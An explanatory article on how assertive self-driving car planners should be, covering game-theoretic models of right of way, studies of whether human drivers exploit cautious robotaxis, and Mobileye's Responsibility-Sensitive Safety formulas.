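# Assertive but safe motion planning and formal right-of-way rules for self-driving cars

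## Why a car that always gives way can be exploited

A self-driving car uses software to drive itself, and a robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers without a driver. One part of the software uses sensor readings to list nearby people and vehicles and guess where each is heading. Another part, the motion planner, chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. On a busy street, much of the planner's difficulty is in timing whether the car reaches a particular patch of road before or after somebody else.

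*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a simple planner for a small test vehicle. The vehicle plans a path to its goal and updates it every second. Every half-second, the software extends the pedestrian's current heading in a straight line, finds where that line crosses the vehicle's path, and calculates when each would reach that point at full speed. If one would clear the point before the other arrived, there is no conflict. Otherwise, the planner either keeps the vehicle's speed or halves it.

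Developers commonly settle such conflicts by having the car yield to pedestrians every time. Soni and Fox explain that people then learn they can step in front of the car whenever they like, so it may hardly move at all. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, had already asked whether pedestrians and human drivers might come to dominate the road at the expense of cars programmed to avoid accidents. Developers must therefore choose how assertive to make the car, meaning how readily its planner claims space or a turn when another road user might contest it.

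### What the law gives the driver who goes first

Right of way, or priority, is the right under the rules to go first where two paths cross or join. Traffic law mostly creates it by requiring someone else to yield. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 21800* (2024), when two vehicles enter an intersection from different highways at the same time, the driver on the left generally yields to the one on the right. Under Section 21803, a driver facing a yield sign waits until it is reasonably safe to proceed, and then other approaching drivers must yield to that driver.

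Drivers must take care even when they have priority. In Britain, the rules in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance". In New Zealand, *The give way rules*, from the transport agency NZTA, requires every road user to avoid a crash whenever they can, even if others should have given way to them.

Under Rule 147 of The Highway Code, if someone pulls out into a driver's path at a junction, the driver should slow down, hold back and let them get clear. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, includes a similar rule in its formal safety model: right of way is given, not taken. This is good advice for avoiding crashes, but because it is public, people can also use it to predict how a law-abiding car will respond if they push in.

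### The game of chicken

The standard game-theory model of two parties who both want to go first is the game of chicken. Each player prefers to go while the other yields, but if both go, each does far worse than by yielding. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and one unit represents the nuisance of letting one other vehicle pass. The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
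|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Car goes** | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

When both yield, both lose time and still have to work out who goes first, so this outcome is worse for each than waiting while the other passes.

A player's best response is the action that serves them best given what the other player does. If the other driver is certain that the car will yield, the driver's payoff is 0 for going and −2 for yielding, so the driver goes. If the driver is certain that the car will go, the payoff is −100 for going and −1 for yielding, so the driver yields. The driver's character and interests are the same in both cases, and the choice differs only because the driver's belief about the car does.

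Two outcomes are therefore stable: the car goes and the driver yields, or the reverse. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by switching alone. The payoffs are symmetric, so they favour neither outcome.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. The car expects −100*p* from going. From yielding it expects −1 × *p* − 2 × (1 − *p*), which comes to *p* − 2. The car is willing to randomise only if these are equal:

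−100*p* = *p* − 2, so *p* = 2/101, or about 2%.

By symmetry, the car also goes with probability 2/101. Both yield in (99/101)² of meetings, about 96%, and both go in (2/101)², about 0.04%. One passes while the other waits in only the remaining 4% or so. Each side's expected payoff is about −1.98 per meeting, which is worse than the −1 it would get if it always waited while the other passed.

Making the crash penalty larger makes stalling more common. If a crash has a payoff of −*C*, each player goes with probability 2/(*C* + 1). At *C* = 1,000, crashes fall to about four in a million meetings, but more than 99% of meetings stall.

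### Commitment, and why software is easy to read

If the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other, a side can gain by fixing the other's belief first. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to his theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible, so that another driver who sees this has to yield. Schelling described this with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance", because the commitment leaves the other party with the last opportunity to prevent the crash.

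*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a commitment more exactly, as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of their own payoffs. In the matrix above, the car would need a penalty of more than 99 for yielding. Going would then be its better action even if the other driver also went, so a driver who knew about the penalty would give way.

It matters that a commitment is both visible and irreversible. The background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared, notes that commitments that are easy to reverse bring little advantage. Both sides can also commit at once. Schelling imagines two parties bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. The equivalent on a road is two drivers who have both sped up.

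A cautious self-driving car is committed to braking whenever another driver contests the space. Quick reactions and strong brakes arguably weaken its bargaining position further, because they let it leave stopping until very late. The car therefore tends to have the last clear chance to avoid a collision, and the other driver can rely on it to brake. This is a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which one player commits first and the other chooses the best response to that commitment. The car is the leader, but because it has committed to braking, the other driver's best response is to push in.

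Experiments with such cars tend to include the same fallback, in which the car gives way if the human does not. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) put people at the wheel of a simulated car at a T-junction where both roads had yield signs. If the self-driving car chose not to stop and the human did not stop either, the self-driving car made an emergency stop. This removes the −100 outcome, where neither stops, from the game, so a human who knows about the emergency stop has little reason to wait. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a car hard-coded to be cautious has to back off for a bully on a one-lane bridge, even when the car has the right of way.

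Soni and Fox have a little direct evidence that people notice the fallback. They had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of their vehicle, which moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a safety operator who could cut the power. The operator had to do so three times. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops in 540 crossings at such a low speed don't show how common this behaviour would be on a street, but the participants' reasoning is what the matrix predicts.

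Human drivers are harder to exploit because somebody who cuts in front of a stranger does not know whether that driver is patient, angry or looking at a phone. With the payoffs above, pushing in is no longer worthwhile if even one driver in fifty would keep going. There is no such doubt with a recognisable self-driving car. Every car in a fleet that runs the same software also responds the same way, so a trick that works on one works on all of them, and anyone who finds it can tell others. In Adam Millard-Ball's crosswalk model, the same logic applies to pedestrians who are sure that the car will stop.

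Having identical cars could also help a fleet. Schelling observed that a side has an advantage in bargaining if it can point to many other negotiations in which a concession now would hurt it. A lone driver who stands firm at a junction will probably never meet the other road user again, so standing firm is unlikely to affect how that person treats them later. A fleet meets the same town's road users every day, and they could learn that its cars stand firm as quickly as they would learn that its cars give way. A fleet is easy to exploit when its cars respond predictably and in a way that rewards pushing in.

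### A right-of-way rule as a shared signal

A right-of-way rule can settle who goes first without the contest of nerve that commitment involves. Suppose two cars reach a California intersection together and both drivers know that the one on the left yields. The driver on the left expects the other to go, so the best response is to yield. The driver on the right expects the other to yield, so the best response is to go. The rule picks one of the two stable outcomes based on the cars' positions, which both drivers can see, rather than on who is braver or in more of a hurry.

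McAdams and Nadler argue in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008) that law can change behaviour simply by making everyone expect the same outcome, which they call the focal point theory of legal compliance. Drivers in a new society would obey a rule to drive on the right mainly to avoid collisions rather than fines.

Even the driver on the left, who loses under the rule, is better off with it, getting −1 compared with −1.98 when both drivers randomise. Schelling made the same point about a bystander who walks into a jammed intersection and starts directing traffic. The drivers obey because the jam clears so much faster that even those who wait longest are better off.

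The signal is not always so clear. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025), which codes traffic rules into a game-theoretic decision module for self-driving cars, distinguishes absolute from relative right of way. A car facing a red light has absolutely low priority. Among cars with a green light, one going straight has relative priority over one turning, but the planner still has to judge the situation. At the unmarked junctions mentioned in The Highway Code, nobody has priority, so drivers face the symmetric game again.

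A car that yields even when it has priority also makes the right-of-way rule an unreliable signal of who will go first. Drivers who should wait for the car learn that they don't have to, and going first becomes their best response. That outcome is as stable as the lawful one, so drivers in this game have no incentive to return to following the rule.

### Collision risk, exploitability and deadlock

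Three measures describe how well a planner handles these encounters. Collision risk is how likely a crash is and how bad it would be; in the matrix, it is the chance that both road users go. Exploitability is how much another road user gains by pushing in, given how the car is known to respond. Deadlock occurs when road users wait for one another and none moves, shown in the matrix as both yielding.

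Suppose there is no rule and the car goes with probability *q* at every meeting. The other driver expects −100*q* from going and *q* − 2 from yielding. Going is therefore better by 2 − 101*q*, which is the car's exploitability.

| How often the car goes | Crash, if the other driver goes | Exploitability | Stall, if the other driver yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | +2 | 100% |
| 1% of the time | 1% | +0.99 | 99% |
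| 2/101 of the time | about 2% | 0 | about 98% |
| 10% of the time | 10% | −8.1 | 90% |
| Always | 100% | −99 | 0% |

A firmer car is harder to exploit and stalls less, but it crashes more often with anyone who fails to yield. A 2% chance that the car will go is enough to remove the reward for pushing in, but it only deters people who know about it and act on it. A distracted driver goes anyway, so a car that goes 2% of the time crashes in one of every fifty such meetings. When two cars with the always-yield software in the top row meet, each waits for the other.

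Adding a right-of-way rule removes most of this conflict, as long as everybody follows it. The car goes when it has priority and waits when it does not, so there are no crashes and no stalls. If a driver who should wait goes anyway and the car brakes, nobody is hurt, but the driver gains 1 by breaking the rule, scoring 0 instead of the −1 for waiting. If the car instead keeps going with some small probability *r*, the driver's expected score is −100*r*, which is worse than waiting once *r* exceeds 1%. But the car could have avoided every resulting crash, and under the British and New Zealand rules, drivers should avoid such crashes.

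On a narrow road, the car can also stop and refuse to back up. This puts both vehicles in the −2 cell, which is worse for the intruder than the −1 of having waited, so a driver who expects this has no reason to push in. The car becomes harder to exploit without any added risk of a crash, but the vehicles stay deadlocked until one retreats. Schelling posed this case in 1956 with two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one.

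A car that yields can get stuck even without a deadlock. Losing one turn carries a penalty of only 1, and the other driver gets through promptly. But at a busy junction, the next driver also pushes in, and then the one after that, so the car keeps waiting while other traffic moves.

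## Do human drivers take advantage of self-driving cars? Road data and simulator experiments

In the game of chicken, a driver who is sure that the other car will yield should push in. Most researchers test whether people do this to self-driving cars by measuring gap acceptance, the choice to enter a space in traffic. The usual measure is the critical gap, the smallest gap a driver will take. If drivers exploit self-driving cars, they should take smaller gaps in front of those cars than in front of human-driven ones. Some studies have found this and others have found no difference. None has shown that drivers take small gaps because they expect the self-driving car to yield.

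### Cutting in front of a Waymo

The most direct road evidence comes from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. A Waymo car's sensors track the vehicles around it, so the recordings show how drivers cut in front of both the Waymo and each other. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for cut-ins. Their software counted a lane change as a cut-in if it met eight conditions. For example, the vehicle had to enter the lane no more than 25 metres ahead of the vehicle it cut in front of and finish near the lane's centre.

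The software found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles. Those human-driven vehicles were all within 75 metres of the Waymo, so both groups of cut-ins came from the same roads and similar traffic. But the researchers did not match each Waymo cut-in with a similar one in front of a human driver, and the two groups differ in more than whether the vehicle behind was a Waymo or human-driven.

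| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed of that vehicle relative to the target | +6.9 km/h | +3.8 km/h |

The median cut-in gap was 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo than in front of human drivers, but the two groups overlap heavily. In a randomly chosen pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the Waymo's gap would be shorter about 57% of the time. Gaps under 5 metres were more common in front of human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel free to do whatever they like to a car that always brakes.

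Drivers cut in front of the Waymo at higher speeds. To check whether this explained the shorter gaps, Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the target was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, and the median gaps were still 7.51 and 9.25 metres. But this check doesn't account for the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The typical driver who cut in front of the Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, so the gap was growing by almost 2 metres every second, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the same figure as a higher closing speed, and therefore as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them.

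Two of the study's figures also conflict. The smallest separation during a cut-in on the Waymo has a median of 12.1 metres, but that separation can't be larger than the gap at entry, which has a median of 7.58 metres. Until someone resolves this, the 2-metre difference is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Who goes first at an all-way stop

Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied intersections where every approach has a stop sign, so no road always has priority. They used data from Waymo and from Lyft, which ran 20 self-driving test cars in Palo Alto, California. They identified about 2,600 conflicts. They counted an encounter as a conflict if two vehicles' paths crossed or merged, the vehicles passed the shared point less than 10 seconds apart, and at least one changed speed substantially.

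The self-driving cars were more cautious than human drivers when they went second. On crossing paths in the Waymo data, self-driving cars reached the shared point an average of 5.3 seconds after a human driver had left it, compared with 4.1 seconds for human drivers who went after another human. In the Lyft data, the averages were 7.4 seconds for self-driving cars and 4.7 seconds for human drivers.

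Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers bullied Lyft's cars more than Waymo's. One of their measures is how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before the point where the two paths cross. When a human driver went first, the required braking averaged 0.65 m/s² for Lyft's cars and 0.39 m/s² for Waymo's, both of which are gentle. In the Lyft data, the figure was 0.61 m/s² for human drivers who went second behind other human drivers, so Lyft's cars were hardly worse off than people were.

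Another measure tracks which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their current speeds. If the vehicle that went first had at some point been due to arrive second, its driver may have sped up to take the lead. Rahmani and colleagues, judging partly by eye from the charts, saw this pattern more often when people went ahead of Lyft's cars than when they went ahead of Waymo's. But the projected order can also flip because the self-driving car slows down early, even if the human driver keeps a steady speed.

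The study's counts also suggest a difference between the companies. In conflicts between a person and a self-driving car, the person went first in 190 of 474 cases with Waymo (40%) and 283 of 496 with Lyft (57%). These counts don't account for who reached the intersection first, which often settles the order at an all-way stop. Local driving habits may matter too, since the Lyft data come from one city and the Waymo data from six.

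### The same car with and without a sticker

In road recordings, a self-driving car both looks and drives differently from the cars around it. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch field test that separated these two differences. One professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. The 18 participants, all men, drove their own cars on a quiet road near Rozenburg. As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, each participant waited in a parking area beside the road and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it.

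The participants' critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius looked self-driving (p = 0.001). They also left less space when they moved back in front of it after overtaking. But they did not consistently follow it more closely, because half of them kept a longer distance behind it and half a shorter one. Soni and colleagues note that behaviour changed only where participants were in front of the Prius and could expect it to keep a safe distance. When following, participants had to keep that distance themselves.

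Before the last three runs with the apparent self-driving car, the researchers gave some participants a note saying that the car avoided risks, could fully detect its surroundings and could predict what others would do. These participants' average critical gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. Other participants read that the car sometimes failed to detect things, and their critical gap did not change significantly. They said they felt safe because a person in the car could take over.

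This is the clearest evidence that the label alone can change behaviour, but it comes from 18 experienced drivers, most of whom worked in technical fields. They also used a hand gesture to show when they would have gone, instead of actually going, so they were not at risk of being hit if they misjudged a gap.

### Cars that always yield, never yield or copy people

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, kept the car's appearance the same and changed how it drove. Fifty drivers from New York City put on virtual-reality headsets and each met a self-driving car 12 times at intersections where both roads had yield signs. The car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both would arrive at about the same time. It then followed one of three programs:

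- The always-yielding car slowed down and crept towards the intersection at a constant low speed. When it reached the edge, it drove through.
- The never-yielding car drove straight through.
- The human-like car used a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers. It kept slowing until the network judged that it could cross.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* and counted who went first. In three of the four intersection layouts, the vehicle on the right had right of way. In these layouts, the self-driving car always had right of way for one group of participants, while participants in the other group always had it. In the fourth layout, the vehicles approached from opposite directions and both turned left, so priority was unclear.

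| How often the human went first | Car had right of way | Human had right of way | Priority unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yielding car | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Human-like car | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Never-yielding car | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

When the self-driving car had right of way, people went ahead of the always-yielding car 18 times as often as they went ahead of the never-yielding one. Part of this difference is mechanical and doesn't show that people were taking advantage of the car. If two vehicles approach an intersection at the same speed and the self-driving car slows down, a person who just keeps going gets there first. A person who meets the never-yielding car usually goes second because the car is already in the intersection.

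The participants also could not tell beforehand which program controlled the next car, because all the cars looked the same and came in random order. They could see that a car was slowing down, but they could not plan in advance to exploit a car known to yield.

Most participants also did not seem to think that the car had priority. Asked what decides who should yield, 46 of the 50 mentioned the order of arrival, and only four mentioned the rule about yielding to the right. A driver who goes ahead of a car that has slowed down and not yet reached the intersection is following the rule that most participants believed in.

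Many participants were also unsure what the always-yielding car was doing. Participants rated themselves about 0.4 points more hesitant with it, on a five-point scale, than with either of the other cars. One waited until it eventually went, and another described its creeping as pushy. The never-yielding car caused the most stress and the human-like car the least, and 20 participants called the never-yielding car aggressive. One participant in Yang and colleagues' study had encountered Waymo's cars in San Francisco and recalled deadlocks in which both vehicles stopped for up to 30 seconds before the participant usually went first.

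The results show that drivers could exploit the always-yielding car by not slowing down, whether or not these drivers intended to. Right of way also made much less difference with this car than with the human-like one. When the car had priority instead of the person, the person went first less often, by 9 percentage points with the always-yielding car and by 24 with the human-like one. The two groups consisted of different people, so these differences are approximate.

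Broaddus and colleagues also modelled what the drivers did with their pedals. A response map is a rule that gives one player's action as a function of what both players have been doing. It resembles the best response in the game of chicken, except that it doesn't assume the player chooses well. Their version is linear:

*u* = *w*ₕ · *x*ₕ + *w*ₐ · *x*ₐ + *b*

Here *u* is how hard the driver accelerates or brakes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The lists *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ contain the positions of the human's car and the self-driving car over a 3-second window that ends half a second earlier to allow for reaction time. The researchers estimated the weights *w*ₕ and *w*ₐ and the constant *b* separately for each combination of layout, program and crossing order.

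In the layout with unclear priority, the fitted maps show people accelerating earlier with the always-yielding car and holding back with the other two. This suggests that drivers were responding to the car's movements as they happened. The models' fit gives only moderate support for this interpretation. Broaddus and colleagues report that every model had a mean squared error below 1, but a model that always predicted no pedal use would also score 1 or less. Most of their models scored considerably better, and the worst scored 0.63.

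### Experiments that found no exploitation

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a driving-simulator study in which 30 people decided whether to overtake a slow car while another vehicle approached from ahead. The same software controlled the oncoming vehicle in both sessions, but in one session it looked self-driving, and in the other an experimenter sat at a second steering wheel and pretended to drive it. Across 3,438 decisions, participants were about as likely to overtake when the oncoming vehicle looked self-driving as when it appeared to have a human driver (p = 0.29).

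Mohammad and colleagues point out that in the experiments that found smaller gaps, participants had been told how the self-driving car would behave. They cite three studies, two of them with pedestrians, that gave participants no such information and found no difference. Such information can't fully explain the Dutch result, because Soni and colleagues found smaller critical gaps even in the runs before participants had read a note.

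The manoeuvre may matter more, because an oncoming car 240 metres or more away can do little to rescue a driver who has misjudged an overtaking move. That leaves drivers less of a safety margin to exploit. In some trials, Mohammad and colleagues had the oncoming vehicle brake briefly, but this did not make participants more likely to overtake. They may not have noticed the braking at that distance.

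In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, drivers spent less time at short following gaps when more of the trucks were automated, the opposite of what we would expect if they were taking advantage of the automation. This was because they were behind trucks more often, not because they had become more careful. They spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at gaps below 1.5 seconds, compared with 13.2% of their time behind trucks. How closely they followed either type of vehicle did not change significantly as more trucks were automated.

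### Three explanations for a short gap

Drivers might exploit a self-driving car by deliberately taking a short gap in front of it, knowing that it will give way where a person might not. This should be most common among drivers who are in a hurry or aggressive, and there is some evidence for both. Soni and colleagues cite a German simulator experiment in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to take a gap at an intersection if the approaching car was self-driving. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic*, aggressive drivers more often turned left without yielding as the share of defensive self-driving cars rose, while defensive drivers' behavior did not change significantly.

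Drivers may also consider a 7-metre gap safer in front of a self-driving car because they trust it to brake and not get distracted, without meaning to take its turn. Studies of car-following offer some support for this explanation, since a driver gains nothing from following a car that tends to yield. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and Talebpour, 2019), nine drivers in the third vehicle of a platoon felt more comfortable behind a self-driving car and kept shorter distances behind it. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed a self-driving car more closely, while sceptics stayed further back.

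The evidence on how people follow self-driving cars is also mixed. The Dutch test found no difference, and Rahmani and colleagues note a warning by Jiao and colleagues that short distances behind self-driving cars in road data may have other causes. These include differences between drivers, the cars' unusual driving patterns and biases that arise because the self-driving car records the data.

The third explanation is that cautious cars leave more space ahead of them, which changes which cut-ins take place even if drivers' attitudes stay the same. Suppose that every driver insists on at least 7 metres to the car behind, has a 5-metre car and aims for the middle of a space. If a self-driving car leaves 20 metres, drivers can enter with 7.5 metres behind them. If human drivers usually leave 10 metres, others can cut in only when someone leaves an unusually long space of, say, 30 metres, which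 gives them 12.5 metres behind. The recorded gaps are then much shorter in front of the self-driving car, although every driver has used the same standard. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate this effect from drivers' intentions with their data.

The explanation matters because a firmer planner deters only people who count on the car to give way. Someone who takes a short gap because they trust the car's brakes may keep doing so, and then firmness only adds risk. If the cause is the car's cautious spacing, the simplest change is to leave a little less room.

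Road data could test the spacing explanation if researchers recorded the gaps that drivers passed up as well as those they entered. They could then estimate the smallest gap that drivers accept in front of each type of car when speed and the available gaps are the same. An experiment could combine the Dutch design with Yang's by varying the label and the driving style independently. If people accepted equally short gaps in front of labelled and unlabelled cars that drove equally cautiously, the label would not explain the short gaps.

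Separating exploitation from trust is harder, because in both cases the driver recognises the car and expects it to brake. The favourable note in the Dutch test mixed the two by describing a car that both avoids risks and detects everything. Researchers could tell one group only that the car reacts quickly, and another only that it always gives way. They could also use a car that brakes reliably to avoid a crash but otherwise closes the gap ahead to protect its place. Drivers who were exploiting the car's willingness to yield should then stop cutting in so closely, while those who trusted its brakes would have less reason to change.

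## Mobileye's rule that right of way is given, not taken

A self-driving car has to respond when somebody takes a short gap in front of it, whatever that person's motive. Mobileye has published an unusually exact account of how it should respond. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe distances, required responses and responsibility for a crash. No car can rule out every crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the driver beside it suddenly swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash.

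One of Mobileye's rules is that right of way is given, not taken. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for somebody who has already gone ahead, if it has room to stop. Intel (2019), then Mobileye's parent company, described this as part of a social contract in which drivers "give up the right of way if others claim it". Intel argued that without the contract, the outcome at a four-way stop would depend on how much each driver valued time and disliked risk, as it does in the game of chicken.

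### When a distance becomes unsafe

The simplest case in RSS is one car following another along a single lane. The rear car must keep far enough back to stop if the front car brakes hard. The minimum safe distance *d* is:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

- *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's speed.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
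- *b* is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to reach.
- *B* is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, pessimistically assuming that it was speeding up. The third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

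The situation becomes dangerous when the actual distance falls below *d*. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and two cars on the same road are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

When a situation becomes dangerous, a vehicle must make a proper response, which means obeying certain limits on braking or steering. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. If the cars crash, responsibility falls on whoever failed to respond properly after the situation became dangerous.

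Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide if all of them respond properly. Cars can collide only during a dangerous period, and every such period starts from a safe distance. A car that starts braking at that distance stops in time, by the definition of *d*.

### Routes that cross

At a junction, neither car is simply behind the other, and one of them may have priority. Version 5 of the paper, from March 2018, deals with this in Definitions 11 to 14. The car closer to the place where the routes meet counts as the one in front. The distance between the cars is then safe if any of these conditions holds:

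- **Stopping short:** The car without priority could accelerate for the response time, brake by *b* and still stop before entering the other route. If neither car has priority, both must be able to do this.
- **Stopping behind:** If the front car braked by *B*, the other car could react, brake by *b* and stay behind it. It doesn't matter which of them has priority.
- **Missing each other:** At every point the routes share, the period in which one car could arrive does not overlap with the period in which the other could.

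When none of these holds any longer, the proper response depends on which condition made the distance safe just before.

| Condition that held until then | Who may drive normally | Who must brake after the response time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping short | The car with priority | The car without priority |
| Stopping behind | The car in front | The car behind |
| Missing each other | Neither | Both |

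Suppose a driver is waiting at a stop sign while a car approaches on the main road. As long as the driver can still stop short of the other car's path, the distance is safe and the main-road car has the right of way. The driver then pulls out and can no longer stop short. If the main-road car is far enough away to stop behind the driver, the distance is still safe, but the driver is now the car in front. The main-road car has to brake if it later gets too close, so priority has in effect passed to the driver who pulled out.

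If the main-road car was already too close, the driver should have braked while there was still room to stop short. A driver who carries on instead is responsible for any crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply these definitions to a car stuck in the middle of a junction. Its light is red, and another car is approaching with a green light. Under RSS, the green light gives the approaching car's route priority, but that car must still brake because it has enough distance to stop behind the stuck car. A rule that always blamed the driver with the red light would let the approaching car hit the stuck one.

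In another of their cases, a pedestrian waits at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. The car can assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it doesn't have to slow down as a precaution. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is beyond its safe distance, the car must brake and let them cross. If the car is closer than that when the pedestrian steps out, and it hits them, the car is not responsible.

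### The fifth rule

The introduction to version 5 doesn't fully agree with Definition 14. In the introduction, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a car with a green light shares responsibility for hitting a red-light runner if it had time to stop. But under Definition 14, the car with priority may "drive normally" if the other car enters within the safe distance. The car with priority may still have time to stop in that case, because the safe distance is calculated from *b*, the braking that the car can be relied on to reach, and a car that brakes harder can often stop in a shorter distance.

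Version 5 lists four rules, and the October 2018 version adds a fifth: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." A car has to take evasive action if it is responding properly but still predicts a crash because of someone else's actions. The earlier version required evasive action when another vehicle cut in too closely from the next lane. The car may break a traffic rule to avoid the crash, for example by crossing a lane line.

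The later version also presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It renames the start of a dangerous period from "blame time" to "danger threshold". Mobileye now explains the right-of-way rule as a way to avoid crashes. Its cars should give up priority when other people break the rules, as human drivers do.

### Response time and braking as an assertiveness setting

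Suppose a car with priority is travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, when another car pulls out ahead of it. The car pulling out has no speed along the main road yet, so *u* is zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the safe distance is:

15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + (15 + 2 × 0.5)² / (2 × 4) = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 m

Changing the response time or the braking moves the boundary considerably.

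| Response time | Braking | Safe distance | Time to cover it at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 39.75 m | 2.7 s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 52.1 m | 3.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 29.1 m | 1.9 s |

A driver who pulls out 45 metres ahead is at fault with the one-second response time, but makes the turn legitimately with either of the other settings. A shorter safe distance therefore gives a self-driving car more usable gaps when it is waiting to enter a busy road, which makes it more assertive. It also means that more people can pull out in front of a self-driving car already on the main road and require it to give way.

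The rule uses the response time and braking of whichever car would have to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that these values can differ between self-driving cars and human drivers, since a self-driving car usually reacts faster and can brake more effectively. If self-driving cars get the values in the bottom row and human drivers get those in the middle row, a person can pull out 30 metres in front of a self-driving car without being at fault, but the self-driving car has to leave that person 52.1 metres. The quick reactions and strong brakes that already weaken the self-driving car's position in the game of chicken therefore also weaken its claim to right of way under the rule.

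A car that pulls out at the safe distance can still force the other car to slow down. In the example with a safe distance of 39.75 metres, suppose the entering car accelerates at 2 m/s² and *B* is 10 m/s². The main-road car can then stay at 15 m/s without getting too close only if the initial gap is at least 87 metres, or 5.8 seconds of driving. A car that enters with a gap between 40 and 87 metres follows the rules but makes the other car slow down.

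Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered defining careful driving as never affecting other road users, but rejected this because a car driven that way would block traffic. They intended RSS to let a car without priority affect others so that it can get into dense traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, treats this as a sixth rule, under which a car changing lanes does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

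Ordinary drivers may rarely come close to the RSS limit when they pull out. In the Dutch field test, even the drivers who had read a favourable note about the car had an average critical gap of 7.6 seconds when it approached at 40 km/h. With the values in the top row, the safe distance at that speed is 24 metres, or 2.2 seconds.

### What a driver gains by pushing in

RSS performs best on collision risk. If everybody responds properly, nobody crashes. If somebody doesn't, the car must still avoid the crash if it can. But the guarantee depends on the formula's assumptions. If the front car brakes harder than *B*, the rear car can hit it while following every rule. The proof also assumes that the car detects the other vehicle and measures its position and speed correctly.

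It is harder to judge how exploitable RSS is, because it assigns responsibility only when there is a crash. If the earlier car with a safe distance of 39.75 metres can actually brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, and it keeps a steady speed during its half-second response time, it can stop in 21.6 metres. The outcome then depends on where the other driver pulls out.

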